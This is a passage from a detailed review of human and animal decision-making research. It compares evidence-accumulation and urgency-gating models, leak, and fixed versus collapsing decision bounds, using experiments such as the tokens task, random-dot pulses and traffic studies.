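The strength of the argument depends on how redundant the evidence is. In the random-dot task, much of the noise is fresh from one moment to the next, so a short memory makes decisions much less accurate. With constant evidence, a filter with time constant τ is only as reliable as a perfect total over the last 2τ seconds. For a drift rate of 1, a noise level of 1 and τ = 0.2, the filter's output is on the correct side of zero about 74% of the time, however long the person has been watching. The perfect total, as calculated earlier, reaches 98% after four seconds.

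### Why the evidence has to change

When the evidence favors one option by the same amount throughout a trial, an accumulator's total grows on average by v per second. The output of a filter settles at E within a few time constants, but after multiplication by the urgency signal ct it averages cEt, which also grows at a constant rate. A researcher who sees a quantity climb steadily to a bound therefore can't tell whether accumulation or urgency is causing it.

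The noise, however, grows with the square root of time in the accumulator and in proportion to time in the urgency-gating model, where urgency magnifies it along with the signal. This difference should affect the distribution of response times, but other parameters affect that distribution too, and a simulation described below shows that the effects are hard to tell apart.

If the evidence favors one option for one second and then favors the other equally strongly, a perfect accumulator without noise takes another full second to return to zero. A filter with a time constant of 0.2 seconds takes 0.14 seconds. The two models predict different preferences for most of the second after the switch. A leaky accumulator with the same time constant would cross zero just as early as the urgency-gating model, whether or not its bound fell, so a quick reversal is evidence for leak. Testing for urgency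 also requires looking at when people commit.

### The tokens task

Cisek and colleagues tested their model with a task in which the evidence changes during each trial. Fifteen tokens start in a central circle and jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, to a circle on the left or the right. The participant guesses which side will end up with more tokens and can answer at any point.

The experimenter can calculate exactly how good a guess is at each moment. Suppose the right circle holds R tokens, the left holds L and C remain in the center, each equally likely to go either way. The right side wins if the left ends with seven tokens or fewer, so

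p(right wins) = (1/2^C) × Σ C!/(k!(C - k)!)

where the sum runs over every number k of remaining tokens that could go left without the left exceeding seven.

With the score at 3 to 1, eleven tokens remain, and they can jump in 2^11 = 2,048 different sequences. The right side loses only if seven or more of them go left. It wins in 1,486 sequences, or 73%. The same lead means more when fewer tokens remain:

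| Score | Tokens left | Sequences in which the leader wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 11 | 1,486 of 2,048 | 73% |
| 6 to 4 | 5 | 26 of 32 | 81% |
| 7 to 5 | 3 | 7 of 8 | 88% |

Someone who always waits for 80% confidence would therefore reject a two-token lead after four tokens but accept it after ten. Her bound on the lead would fall even though she still required the same confidence, so researchers who use this task to study urgency have to base their analysis on the probability.

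Cisek and colleagues' critical comparison in 2009 was between two kinds of trial that differ only in how they begin. The first few tokens favor the eventual winning side in a bias-for trial and the eventual losing side in a bias-against trial. If three tokens jump one way and the next three jump the other way, the score is 3 to 3 in both kinds of trial, and the displays are equivalent from then on. A person who responds to the current display should take equally long in both, while a person who has been adding up the display over time should still be influenced by the first tokens. They found no difference in decision times and concluded that people were not accumulating evidence.

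This conclusion depends on what counts as evidence. Suppose the person accumulates the lead shown on the screen. Over the six jumps of the bias-for trial, the lead is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which adds up to 9. In the bias-against trial it adds up to -9, so she should be much slower. But suppose she accumulates only the jumps, counting +1 for a token that goes one way and -1 for a token that goes the other. Her total after six jumps is then 0 in both trials. It also matches the lead on the screen at every point, so a perfect accumulator of jumps would produce the same result as a person with no memory.

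Trueblood, Heathcote and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in a reanalysis. Given a smooth signal for the direction of token movement, the diffusion model reproduced the similar decision times, as did the urgency-gating model. The 2009 paper also included a version with novel evidence, but in that version evidence was present for only one millisecond after each jump and absent for the next 199. The objection seems arithmetically correct to me, and it considerably weakens the original experiment.

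The 2012 experiments by Thura and colleagues also used changing evidence, and the results again suggested a brief time constant. As in the 2009 work, the researchers compared models mainly through qualitative predictions, so their conclusions also depend on whether they correctly identified an accumulator's predictions.

### Does early evidence last?

A more direct test is to insert a short burst of misleading or helpful evidence at the start of a trial and see whether it affects the eventual choice. Winkel and colleagues (2014) found that it did, which appears to refute fast leak.

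Carland, Thura and Cisek replied that the test was not fair, because the decisions were too quick. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) accept this in *The computations that support simple decision-making*. If the urgency-gating model's low-pass filter has a time constant of 0.2 seconds, evidence that is 0.3 seconds old still has 22% of its original weight, so even this model predicts that early evidence will have some effect on a fast response. A fair test needs decisions that last several times longer than the filter's time constant.

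Hawkins and colleagues (2015) instead compared the models on existing data from tasks with constant evidence, and argued that the shape of the response-time distribution distinguishes them. Accumulation should produce a long tail of slow responses, and urgency gating a more symmetrical distribution. People usually show the long tail, which favored accumulation. Thura (2016) answered that all the rival models fit constant-evidence data well, and that researchers need to vary both the evidence during a trial and the pressure to be fast or accurate to estimate leak and urgency precisely.

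Trueblood and colleagues later checked the claim about distribution shape by simulating many combinations of leak, urgency and bound. Strongly skewed distributions came almost only from models in which accumulation outweighed urgency, while weakly skewed ones came both from these models and from models in which urgency outweighed accumulation. Hawkins and colleagues were therefore right about the long tail, but a symmetrical distribution isn't enough to infer urgency.

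Cisek's group repeated the pulse experiment with slower decisions in 2016, as he describes in his lecture. Participants judged random-dot motion with only 3% coherence, and on some trials a brief pulse of extra motion arrived 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds after the start. To slow participants down without changing the instructions, the group mixed these trials with others in which the motion could become stronger if they waited. Of 44 participants, 42 became significantly slower on the unchanged trials.

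If people slow down by raising a fixed bound on a running total, every pulse should affect the slower decisions, even the earliest. If they slow down by lowering their urgency, the effect of early pulses should leak away before people commit. Among the faster participants, pulses at 100 and 200 milliseconds affected decisions in the fast condition, but the pulse at 400 came too late to affect them. In the slow condition, the pulses at 200 and 400 affected decisions and the pulse at 100 did not. Cisek puts the time constant of the leak at 100 to 250 milliseconds and claims that no setting of the diffusion model can explain the pattern.

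The result is more persuasive than the original tokens experiment because the window in which a pulse mattered moved later when people slowed down. Among the slower participants, however, no pulse had a significant effect in either condition. Fast leak could explain why early pulses had no significant effect on them, but the effect could also have been too weak to detect against the variation in slow responses.

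Evans, Hawkins and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result. They recruited 70 people, excluded five for low accuracy, and showed them random dots. Every trial began with a 467-millisecond pulse, during which the share of dots moving together rose to 15% and fell back to zero. The main evidence then grew gradually to 40%, taking about one second at the fastest rate and more than four at the slowest. Half the pulses pointed in the same direction as the main evidence and half in the opposite direction. Some trials had no main evidence after the pulse.

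The researchers expected a leaky model to predict that the pulse would matter less when the main evidence arrived slowly, because the pulse had more time to fade, whereas a perfect accumulator should show a constant effect. The effect was constant, with the data favoring no change over a change by 19 to 1 for response times and by 39 to 1 for accuracy. With no main evidence, people still tended to choose the direction of the pulse, even though they often took a long time to answer.

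Evans and colleagues then simulated both models to check whether they made the predictions attributed to them, a step that earlier studies had mostly skipped. The urgency-gating model, with its time constant fixed at 100 milliseconds, also predicted a constant effect, because it predicted almost no effect at any speed. The 19-to-1 and 39-to-1 odds therefore don't distinguish the models. The size of the effect does distinguish them, since participants showed a clear difference between helpful and misleading pulses.

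A second analysis had the same problem. Within each condition, the accuracy advantage from a helpful pulse disappeared for responses slower than about two seconds, which looks like an effect of leak. But the diffusion model with drift variability also predicted this.

The full distributions of responses favored the diffusion model. On trials with main evidence, the diffusion model underestimated the median correct response time by 27 milliseconds and accuracy by 0.4%, while the urgency-gating model underestimated them by 445 milliseconds and 16%. Its growing urgency magnified the noise so much that it produced too few slow responses and too many errors. It did better on the fastest responses after helpful pulses, and both models fitted the errors badly.

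This is strong evidence against one version of urgency gating, with a very short memory and an urgency signal that starts at zero. When Evans and colleagues estimated the time constant from the data, the model improved, although it still did worse than the diffusion model overall. On trials without main evidence, it did about as well or better. But a longer time constant makes the model more like an accumulator, so the improvement came from weakening the claim that distinguished it. They also considered letting urgency vary with the rate at which evidence arrived. To fit the data, urgency would have had to be weaker on slow trials and stronger on fast ones, which is the reverse of what an urgency signal is supposed to do.

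### Estimating leak and urgency together

Most of this exchange compared models at opposite extremes. If people are somewhere in between, such a comparison will favor whichever model happens to be closer to their behavior in a given task. Trueblood, Heathcote and colleagues built a model that covers the full range between these extremes and estimated where people fall within it. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt and Australian researchers collaborate to solve decades-long debate about decision making* (2020) announced the work, though its title overstates what the experiments showed.

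Their urgency signal is b + mt, where b is its starting level and m its growth per second. What matters is the ratio k = m/b. Dividing the signal by b gives 1 + kt, so if k is 1, urgency doubles in the first second and the equivalent bound falls by half. If k is 0, urgency is constant. The original urgency-gating model corresponds to an infinite k, because its signal starts at zero. If evidence leaks at a rate L, which is 1/τ, the product y of urgency and filtered evidence follows

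dy = [(1 + kt)E + (k/(1 + kt) - L) y] dt

where the noise is part of E. With k and L both zero, only E dt remains, and this is the diffusion model.

Before running any experiments, the researchers did a parameter recovery study, simulating data from known values of k and L and trying to estimate them. With constant evidence they failed, even with 1,000 trials per data set, because it was practically impossible to tell a person dominated by accumulation from one dominated by urgency. When the evidence reversed once, 0.2 seconds into some trials, they could distinguish low, medium and high values of both parameters. They still could not measure very slow leak, because within a single trial it looks the same as no leak.

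The experiments used a flickering grid of 400 orange and blue squares. Participants reported which color was more common, and on half the trials in the main blocks the majority switched to the other color partway through. In the first experiment, the majority was either 57% or 53%, and the switch came after 350 milliseconds. Later experiments varied the time of the switch. In the last one, the colors represented the odds of winning or losing $5 in a hypothetical gamble.

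| What varied | People analysed | Urgency ratio k | Time constant of leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | 34 | about 1 | 200–250 ms |
| Time of the switch | 30 | about 1.6 | about 250 ms |
| Strength and time | 29 | 0.95 | about 250 ms |
| Strength and time, with gambles | 27 | 1.5 | 180 ms |

These values put people between the corners on urgency, but close to the urgency-gating model in how quickly evidence fades. The support for urgency is less consistent than the table suggests. A model without growing urgency fitted much worse than the combined model in the first experiment, but about equally well in the second. Participants also had only two seconds to respond, and a deadline gives people a good reason to lower their bounds even if they would not otherwise do so.

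In the experiments, early evidence also changed how people processed later evidence, an effect that neither side had built into its models. In the first experiment, weak evidence produced a drift rate of about 0.03 and strong evidence about 0.06. When strong evidence for the other color followed weak evidence, the drift rate should have changed to -0.06, but it reached only -0.02. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the drift rate kept its original sign, so people continued to drift towards a color that was no longer in the majority. The effects were larger when the early evidence lasted longer. Participants could barely detect the switches even when asked to look for them, so they were probably not discounting the new evidence deliberately.

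This could reconcile some of the pulse experiments. If an early pulse changes how a person reads later evidence, it can have a lasting effect without remaining in the running total. Evans and colleagues had warned that their qualitative predictions assumed an unchanging response to the stimulus. But the same finding makes leak harder to measure. A persistent early effect no longer implies good memory, and a model that omits this influence may misestimate the time constant.

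### Tokens that disappear

In the original tokens task, the tokens stayed on the screen after they jumped. Participants could get all the relevant information by looking at the display just before answering, so they had no reason to accumulate evidence during the trial. In *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021) tested 15 people on the original version and on one in which each token vanished soon after landing.

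When the tokens stayed, decision times averaged 1.81 seconds on bias-against trials and 1.85 seconds on bias-for trials, repeating the 2009 finding. The data favored no difference by about 4 to 1. When the tokens vanished, people decided faster on bias-against trials (1.65 seconds) than on bias-for trials (1.83 seconds), and the data favored a difference by about 17 to 1. An accumulator that still carried the misleading early evidence should be slower on bias-against trials.

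Imperfect memory for the tokens explains the reversal. Suppose a person's count loses 10% of its value with each jump. On a bias-against trial, three tokens go to the wrong side and then three go to the correct side. The score is level, but her count is 0.73 tokens higher for the correct side because she remembers the recent tokens better. On a bias-for trial, the order is reversed, and her count is 0.73 tokens higher for the wrong side. She is therefore closer to choosing correctly at this point on the bias-against trial.

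Ferrucci and colleagues built this kind of leaky memory into both models. The urgency-gating model reproduced the average time of correct decisions to within a millisecond and of errors to within 26 milliseconds. The accumulation model was off by 72 milliseconds for correct decisions and 115 for errors, and it predicted no difference between the two kinds of trial. But the accumulation model appears to have accumulated the remembered score rather than the individual jumps, because it predicted slower bias-against decisions when the tokens stayed on the screen, so the objection to the 2009 experiment also applies here. The vanishing tokens show that people forget, and a leaky count of jumps would favor the same trials even without urgency.

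The urgency-gating model is no longer clearly the best explanation even for the tokens task. Barendregt and colleagues report that bounds which adapt to expected changes in the task explain human response times better than either fixed bounds or urgency gating. Smith and Ratcliff (2022) attribute the urgency-gating model's success to its flexibility. A model with adjustable memory and urgency can become more like an accumulator when the data require it, and a good fit achieved that way doesn't support the original proposal.

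### Separate evidence for urgency and for leak

The tokens task provides evidence for urgency that doesn't depend on whether the decider's memory of earlier evidence leaks. Because the experimenter knows the probability of success at every moment, they can look up how confident a decider could have been when committing to a choice. Thura, Cos, Trung and Cisek did this with two monkeys in 2014 and found that the monkeys committed at lower probabilities on longer trials. When the researchers shortened the delay between choice and reward, the monkeys' estimated urgency started at a higher level.

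Slower tasks show a similar separation. In *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings*, participants drew pieces of information one at a time and decided when to stop. In a single statistical model, they were more likely to stop when the latest draw strengthened the evidence, when the earlier evidence was already strong and when they had made more draws. The effect of the number of draws is consistent with urgency, and the effect of earlier evidence suggests that people had not simply discarded it.

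The evidence for weak accumulation is more mixed. The 2016 pulse experiment and the grid experiments suggest that people retain evidence for about a quarter of a second or less, while Evans and colleagues found that early pulses mattered in decisions lasting several times longer. *Representation of Perceptual Evidence in the Human Brain* describes a task in which the evidence was the position of a jumping dot. Participants' choices correlated at about 0.3 with the dot's current position and about 0.7 with the sum of its positions so far. These results rule out the possibility that participants responded only to the latest dot. Participants could still have relied on a moderately leaky total, because it would also resemble the sum.

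Time pressure may change both leak and the bound. In *Secondary motor integration as a final arbiter in sensorimotor decision-making*, participants decided whether pictures showed faces or cars, under instructions to be either fast or accurate. The instruction to be fast lowered their estimated bounds and made evidence leak away faster, but drift rates showed no clear change. People in a hurry may therefore settle for less evidence and also retain less of what they have seen, and researchers could not tell from response times alone how much each contributed.

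## What fits to choices and response times have found

Much of the research on whether bounds fall uses displays that stay the same until the person responds, although changing the evidence during a trial helps researchers measure leak. Researchers fit a fixed-bound model and a falling-bound model to the same choices and response times to see which describes them better. The broadest comparisons favored a fixed bound for most people, but experiments that gave people a reason to lower their bounds have often found that they did, especially under deadlines.

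### How the comparison works

Given values for its parameters, a model predicts the probability of each response at each moment. Multiplying these probabilities for all the responses a person made gives the likelihood of her data. A computer adjusts the drift rate, the bound, the non-decision time and any other parameters until the likelihood is as high as possible. The researcher does this for both models and compares the results.

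A model whose bound can either fall or stay level never fits worse than the same model with a fixed bound, because it can set the fall to zero. It usually fits slightly better even if the person's bound is fixed, since the extra freedom lets it match chance patterns in the data. Researchers therefore penalize extra parameters, most often with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) - 2 ln(L)

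Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of responses and L is the highest likelihood the model reached. The model with the lower BIC wins. Each extra parameter adds ln(n), so a falling-bound model must make the data considerably more likely to beat a fixed-bound one:

| Responses | With one extra parameter | With two extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times as likely | 100 times |
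| 1,000 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Suppose 30 people each give 1,000 responses, and a falling bound with two extra parameters makes each person's data 150 times as likely as a fixed bound does. BIC still favors the fixed bound for every person, by odds of about 7 to 1. The researcher would report a score of 30 to 0 for the fixed bound, even though the falling bound improved each person's fit by more than chance usually would. The Akaike information criterion, a common alternative, has a penalty of only 2 per parameter, however many responses there are. It favors the falling bound if that bound makes the data more than about 7 times as likely, so it would favor the falling bound for all 30 people.

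If the bounds fell steeply, a collapsing-bound model would score better under either penalty, so the choice of penalty matters most when the fall is slight. Malhotra and colleagues estimated that the best bounds for some of the published experiments would, in theory, fall only slightly.

Bornstein and Shvartsman object that BIC applies the same penalty to every parameter, whether it hardly changes a model's predictions or lets the model fit almost anything. They would prefer a penalty that depends on how much flexibility each parameter adds.

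The result also depends on which fixed-bound model the falling-bound model is compared with. Modellers usually let the drift rate and starting point vary between trials. Drift variability can account for inaccurate slow responses, so including it makes the fixed-bound model much harder to outperform.

### The broadest comparisons

Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, fitted fixed-bound and falling-bound models to nine data sets from people and monkeys, covering three kinds of task. The fixed-bound model included variability between trials. One of the two falling-bound models included the same variability, and the other did not. This study is separate from the 2015 comparison of accumulation and urgency gating described in the previous section.

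When both models included variability, the fixed-bound model did better for most people and the falling-bound model did better for most monkeys. When the falling-bound model had no variability, the fixed-bound model did better for half the monkeys and a smaller majority of people. The fixed-bound model had the better BIC overall, but the results differed considerably between experiments.

Some people's data must therefore have favored the fixed bound in the first comparison and the falling bound in the second. The smaller penalty is the only possible reason, because removing variability from a model cannot improve its fit. For these people, a falling bound explained the data well enough that the variability parameters improved the fit by less than their penalty. Some of the monkeys' data shifted the other way, from the falling bound to the fixed one. Removing variability worsened the fit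 to their data by more than the smaller penalty could offset, which suggests that a falling bound alone could not account for their behavior.

Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith studied only human participants in *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (2016). They ran four new experiments in which participants judged how many items a display contained, and reanalyzed two published experiments on judging the direction of motion. BIC favored the fixed bound over the collapsing bound in all six experiments.

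One study of six experiments compared fixed and falling bounds using a method that accounts for how well each model can imitate the other. The researcher simulates data from both fitted models, then fits both models to each simulated data set. This shows how much better the falling-bound model typically fits than the fixed-bound model when the true bound falls, and when it is fixed. The researcher then checks which of these two differences is closer to the difference in the real data. Data from five of the six experiments favored a fixed bound or a negligible fall.

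The best-fitting falling bounds were also nearly flat, and they produced response-time distributions shaped like those from fixed bounds. The penalty can't explain this, because it affects only which model is chosen, not the bound height estimated within each model. But Voskuilen and colleagues found that the falling-bound model's parameters were hard to recover from data, so a flat estimate is weaker evidence than it looks.

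### Whether the fitted bound had the right shape

In their main analysis, Hawkins and colleagues modelled the bound as a Weibull function with a fixed shape and fitted only where it started and ended. Bornstein and Shvartsman object that a poor fit for one assumed shape doesn't rule out a rational falling bound, since deadlines and mixed difficulty require different shapes. Hawkins and colleagues let the shape vary in a second analysis but did not report its results.

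The shape chosen for the bound can greatly affect how much collapse a fit finds. Suppose a person's bound is the hyperbolic one from the first section, which falls from 1.5 to 1.2 after half a second and to 1 after one second, but a researcher fits a Weibull bound that drops late, with k = 3 and τ = 2 seconds. Even if the Weibull bound also starts at 1.5 and ends at a floor of 0.5, it is still at 1.48 after half a second and 1.38 after one. The fit might improve if the bound started lower and fell less, so a person whose bound fell quickly could appear to have a nearly level one.

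Bornstein and Shvartsman would have liked to see the fixed bound compared with bounds calculated from theory for each task. They also suggest studying tasks in which a falling bound is known to be the best policy, such as those with uncertain deadlines or an unannounced mixture of easy and hard items. Their point is good, but it holds only if the researcher chooses the bound's shape in advance, because proposing another shape after each poor fit makes the theory impossible to refute.

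Bhui (2019) ran an experiment that linked the strength of the evidence to the difference in value between the options. This gave him precise control over the distribution of values, which consumer goods would not have allowed because people value them differently. Falling bounds fitted most participants better than fixed ones, and a shape derived from theory fitted better than a generic one. Even the simplest fixed-bound model reproduced average response times and accuracy well, so comparing averages would not have revealed the difference.

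### Practice and delayed feedback

The difference between people and monkeys in the 2015 survey may be due more to training and rewards than to species. Boehm and colleagues, who include three of the survey's authors, present four of the data sets as examples, two from monkeys and two from people. The bound clearly fell in one monkey data set and one human data set. In the other two, the estimated falling bound was so close to the fixed one that the extra parameters did not improve the fit enough to justify including them.

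Practice may explain the difference, since the monkeys had far more of it. The survey also included data from a human experiment by Palmer and colleagues (2005) and a replication by Hawkins and colleagues. A falling bound better described the original participants, who had trained extensively before the experiment, while a fixed bound better described the participants in the replication, who had not. Training plausibly explains this result, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

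Practice might matter because people need time to find a good stopping rule. Bornstein and Shvartsman explain that people have to adjust several aspects of their behavior at once, which probably takes long experience with feedback. Learning would be slower still because, as noted earlier, a good rule brings only a small gain.

Boehm and colleagues also link falling bounds to delayed feedback, where the reward for a correct response cannot come until a set time after the display appears. If that time is one second, someone who responds correctly after 0.4 seconds still has to wait another 0.6 for her reward. She can therefore gather evidence throughout the first second without delaying the reward, but taking any longer postpones it. A bound that starts high and drops after the first second would suit this task, even if every item were equally hard.

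Evans and Hawkins (2019) tested people under conditions like those in monkey experiments, with delayed feedback and extensive practice. The participants' response times were distributed more symmetrically than people's usually are, and so more like monkeys', as one would expect if a falling bound had shortened the tail of slow responses.

### Deadlines, instructions and rewards

Evans, Hawkins and Brown (2019), in *The Role of Passing Time in Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in which a falling bound was the best policy. Deadlines encouraged falling bounds most strongly, and instructions to respond quickly had a smaller effect. Asking participants to maximize their reward rate, in a task designed to favor that goal, did not lead them to lower their bounds.

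The last result is some evidence against the idea that people lower their bounds to earn more per unit of time, though they might learn to do so with more practice or a larger gain. People can notice a missed deadline on the trial where it happens, but they would need many trials to notice a slightly poor reward rate, if they noticed it at all. Evans and colleagues suggest that their results offer a new explanation for the difference between people and monkeys. If so, part of that difference may come from how strongly each experiment rewards speed.

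Katsimpokis and colleagues (2020) found that instructions to be fast or accurate changed the height of the bound, while deadlines changed how quickly it fell. Someone told to be quick may decide to require less evidence from the start, whereas someone with two seconds to respond can start with a high bound if she lowers it before time runs out. In a study that combines instructions and deadlines, researchers could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

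Karşılar and colleagues (2014) did not find strong support for falling bounds in people who had to respond before a deadline. People may sometimes respond early enough that the deadline rarely matters, in which case a low fixed bound would work almost as well as a falling one.

### Mixed response rules and mixed difficulty

Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018), in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, combined two response rules in a random-dot experiment. Participants responded when ready on some trials and had to respond at a signal on others. The researchers found strong evidence for collapsing bounds and attributed the collapse to the mixture of response rules and motion strengths.

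A signal to respond that can arrive before the person is ready gives her much the same reason to lower her bound as an uncertain deadline does. The forced responses also help with the fitting, because they show how accuracy improves with viewing time when the experimenter controls it. This makes it harder to fit the free responses with an implausible drift rate. Because the experiment mixed both response rules and motion strengths, its overall result can't show how much each contributed to the fall in the bound.

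Mixed difficulty alone may sometimes be enough to favor falling bounds. Boehm and colleagues cite several studies in which the evidence ranged from pure noise to very strong, and falling bounds fit the behavior of both people and monkeys better. They add that the 2015 survey did not consistently find falling bounds in tasks with mixed difficulty. The pure-noise trials could matter here, since toss-ups most favor a falling bound.

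People can also become willing to decide on less evidence when each additional piece costs more. Boehm and colleagues describe older experiments in which participants bought information one unit at a time, up to a known maximum, and each unit cost more than the last. The policy with the smallest expected loss was to require less evidence after each purchase, and participants broadly followed it. The experimenters could observe how much information people bought instead of inferring it from response times.

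In most of these cases, the penalty or risk of waiting grows during the decision because the next unit of information costs more, the deadline approaches, or a period without a penalty for waiting ends. Asking people to maximize reward rate does not create a growing penalty, because at a constant reward rate each second of waiting forgoes the same amount of reward. That could be another reason why the request failed to lower people's bounds, although a mixture of easy and hard items, if the task included one, would still have given them some reason to lower their bounds.

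### Choices about value

People also seem to lower their bounds when they choose between options by preference. Olschewski and colleagues (2025) found support for falling bounds in such choices even without added time pressure. These choices have no objectively correct answer, so slow ones can become less consistent rather than less accurate. For example, someone who usually prefers one option might choose it nine times out of ten when she decides quickly but only six times out of ten when she takes longer.

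These findings matter because much of the earlier support for urgency came from tasks with changing information. When the display stays the same, a person has no need to discount early evidence or wait for better evidence, so a falling bound is more likely to reflect how she decides when to stop. However, slow choices may come disproportionately from pairs she finds hard to compare, which could make those choices less consistent even under a fixed bound.

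### Decisions in traffic

Drivers and pedestrians have a reason to lower their bounds, since the chance to cross safely may soon pass. In the review by Bontje and colleagues, 10 of the 28 publications included at least one model with a falling bound, and 17 used only bounds that stayed fixed during a decision. The other did not fit an accumulation model.

The falling bounds in these models depend on the traffic situation and not directly on how long the person has been deliberating. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, uses

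b = b₀ f(TTA)

where b₀ is the full height of the bound and TTA is the time until the oncoming car arrives. The function f is close to 1 when the car is far away, falls to one half at a chosen arrival time and approaches 0 when the car is very near. If the chosen time is three seconds, the driver needs half the usual evidence when the car is three seconds away, whether she has been waiting for one second or four. If the car brakes and its arrival time increases, the same formula makes her bound rise.

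In that study, a model with a fixed bound fit the drivers' choices, but only a model with both a falling bound and a changing drift rate captured the pattern of response times. A falling bound also improved the fit in a 2025 study of pedestrians who had less and less time to cross, but it did not in a later study of left turns or in one of overtaking.

Both of those later studies included vehicles that changed speed, so the opportunity to act did not always disappear at a steady rate, which might explain why a falling bound was less useful. But the overtaking researchers also refitted their earlier data, for which they had tried only falling bounds, and found that a fixed bound did about as well. They preferred the fixed bound because it was simpler.

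Other traffic data are difficult to explain with any steadily falling bound. In models of emergency braking and steering, the fitted bounds hardly changed, even though one would expect urgency to be greatest there. Two studies that estimated a separate bound for each condition found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate arrival times. A bound that only falls as the vehicle approaches can't produce this pattern.

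The review's evidence is also less varied than its 28 publications suggest, because 23 of them share at least one author with the review. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled the data from all participants, so their estimates can't show how many individuals lowered their bounds. In traffic, a falling bound and a changing drift rate can also explain some of the same responses, because as a car approaches, the driver has less time to act and her view of its distance and speed changes.

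## Why a fixed bound can look like a falling one

A falling bound can fit a person's responses better than a fixed one even if that person never lowered their bound. Their slow responses may have come from harder items, or they may have kept separate totals of evidence for the two options when the model has only one total. The researcher may also have misjudged how much of each response time went to deliberation, which distorts the estimated shape of the bound.

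### Hard items among the slow responses

Suppose half of a person's items have a drift rate of 2 and the other half have a drift rate of 0.25, with s = 1, and she keeps her bound fixed at 1. She gets 98% of the easy items and 62% of the hard ones right. Within each kind, her slow responses are as accurate as her fast ones. But she finishes the easy items sooner, so hard items make up a growing share of the decisions that are still open. For every hard item that ends at time t, about 3.65 exp(-1.97t) easy items end at the same time. At the start, more than three easy items end for every hard one, but after two seconds, about one easy item ends for every fourteen hard ones.

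| Decision time | Share of easy items | Correct | Apparent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 s | 78% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 s | 69% | 87% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 s | 58% | 83% | 0.70 |
| 1 s | 34% | 74% | 0.47 |
| 2 s | 7% | 65% | 0.27 |

The last column shows the bound a researcher would calculate from accuracy, using the formula in the first section, if they assumed that every item had the average drift rate of 1.125. The bound appears to fall by almost three quarters in two seconds, although it was fixed.

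The same mixture makes correct responses faster than errors (0.68 seconds on average, compared with 0.96) because about 95% of the errors come from the hard items. Fudenberg and colleagues note that researchers adopted changing bounds partly to explain why correct responses are often faster than errors, but a fixed bound can explain this too.

If the researcher knows which items are easy, she can analyze them separately. Drift variability is harder to deal with because it affects items of the same nominal difficulty. Suppose the drift rate varies from trial to trial around an average of v, following a normal distribution with variance η², and the bound stays at a. Averaging over the possible drift rates gives

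conditional accuracy at time t = 1 / (1 + exp(-2va/(s² + η²t)))

A hyperbolic bound, a/(1 + ct), produces exactly this curve with a single drift rate when c = η²/s². The hyperbolic bound in the first section started at 1.5 and gave accuracies of 95%, 88%, 82% and 73% at zero, one, two and four seconds. A bound that stays at 1.5 gives the same four figures if the drift rate has a variance of 0.5. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy of the responses alone, however many she collects.

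Response times can help distinguish the two explanations, because drift variability does not cut off slow decisions as a falling bound does. In this example, 4% to 5% of decisions are still unfinished after four seconds with the fixed bound, compared with less than 0.1% with the falling one. The distinguishing evidence therefore comes mostly from a few very slow responses, some of which may be slow because the person was distracted.

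### Two totals instead of one

In the earlier example of a race to five points, an option that wins after n pieces of evidence leads by 10 - n. Suppose each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of favoring the correct option:

| Pieces of evidence | Score | Lead | Share of decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5-0 | 5 | 9% | 88% |
| 6 | 5-1 | 4 | 19% | 84% |
| 7 | 5-2 | 3 | 24% | 77% |
| 8 | 5-3 | 2 | 25% | 69% |
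| 9 | 5-4 | 1 | 23% | 60% |

Every item here is equally hard, and the person always requires five points. Accuracy still drops steadily with time, and there is no long tail of slow responses because no decision takes more than nine pieces of evidence. A fixed count therefore produces both signs of a falling bound, whereas drift variability produces only the drop in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues generated response times from an accumulator model with fixed bounds and evidence that varied continuously in strength. For each of four combinations of average evidence and noise, they then worked forward in small time steps, choosing the bounds at each step that made a diffusion model produce the same proportion of responses as the accumulator. The resulting bounds fell over time, and the diffusion model with these bounds closely reproduced the accumulator's choices and response times.

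In general, however, the two bounds were asymmetric. When the evidence clearly favored the upper option, the lower bound fell to zero faster. A person could not set her bounds this way in advance without knowing which option was correct. When Zhang and colleagues forced the bounds to be symmetric, the match stayed close for weak evidence but was worse for stronger evidence. An experiment with some easy items is therefore more likely to distinguish the two models.

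*Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion of Collapsing Choice Boundaries* shows through simulations that diffusion models fitted to data from accumulators systematically favor a collapsing bound, even when the accumulators' bounds are fixed. The preprint calls this the collapsing boundary illusion and supports the argument with mathematical analysis and new analyses of three behavioral data sets. Fitting the wrong kind of model can also distort comparisons between conditions, so that a researcher mistakes a difference in drift rates for a difference in bounds, or the reverse.

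The strength of this objection depends on whether people keep a separate total for each option. Zhang and colleagues say experiments are usually taken to favor diffusion models, although some studies favor accumulators. Kvam (2024), in *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions*, explains why the question is hard to settle. People often respond faster when both options are attractive, even if the difference between them is the same. Separate totals would explain this, because both would grow faster. But a diffusion model can also produce the effect if it assumes that attractive pairs give noisier evidence.

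Kvam also treats the two models as points on a scale, defined by the angle between the directions that represent the two options. In an accumulator model, the directions are 90 degrees apart, like the axes of a graph, so evidence for one option does not count against the other. In a diffusion model, they are 180 degrees apart, so evidence for one option always counts against the other. Kvam makes this angle a parameter that researchers can estimate from choices and response times, so they don't have to assume either extreme.

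Another of his tests uses the evidence a person saw before responding. A diffusion model stops only when one option has a clear lead, so balanced evidence should rarely end a decision. A plot of the average net evidence from many trials should therefore have two peaks with a gap between them. In an accumulator model, balanced evidence brings both options closer to winning, so the gap should be much smaller. The test requires a record of what the person saw, and it works poorly with rapidly changing displays. If a display changes 60 times a second and a response takes 200 milliseconds to execute, the record includes 12 images that appeared after the decision.

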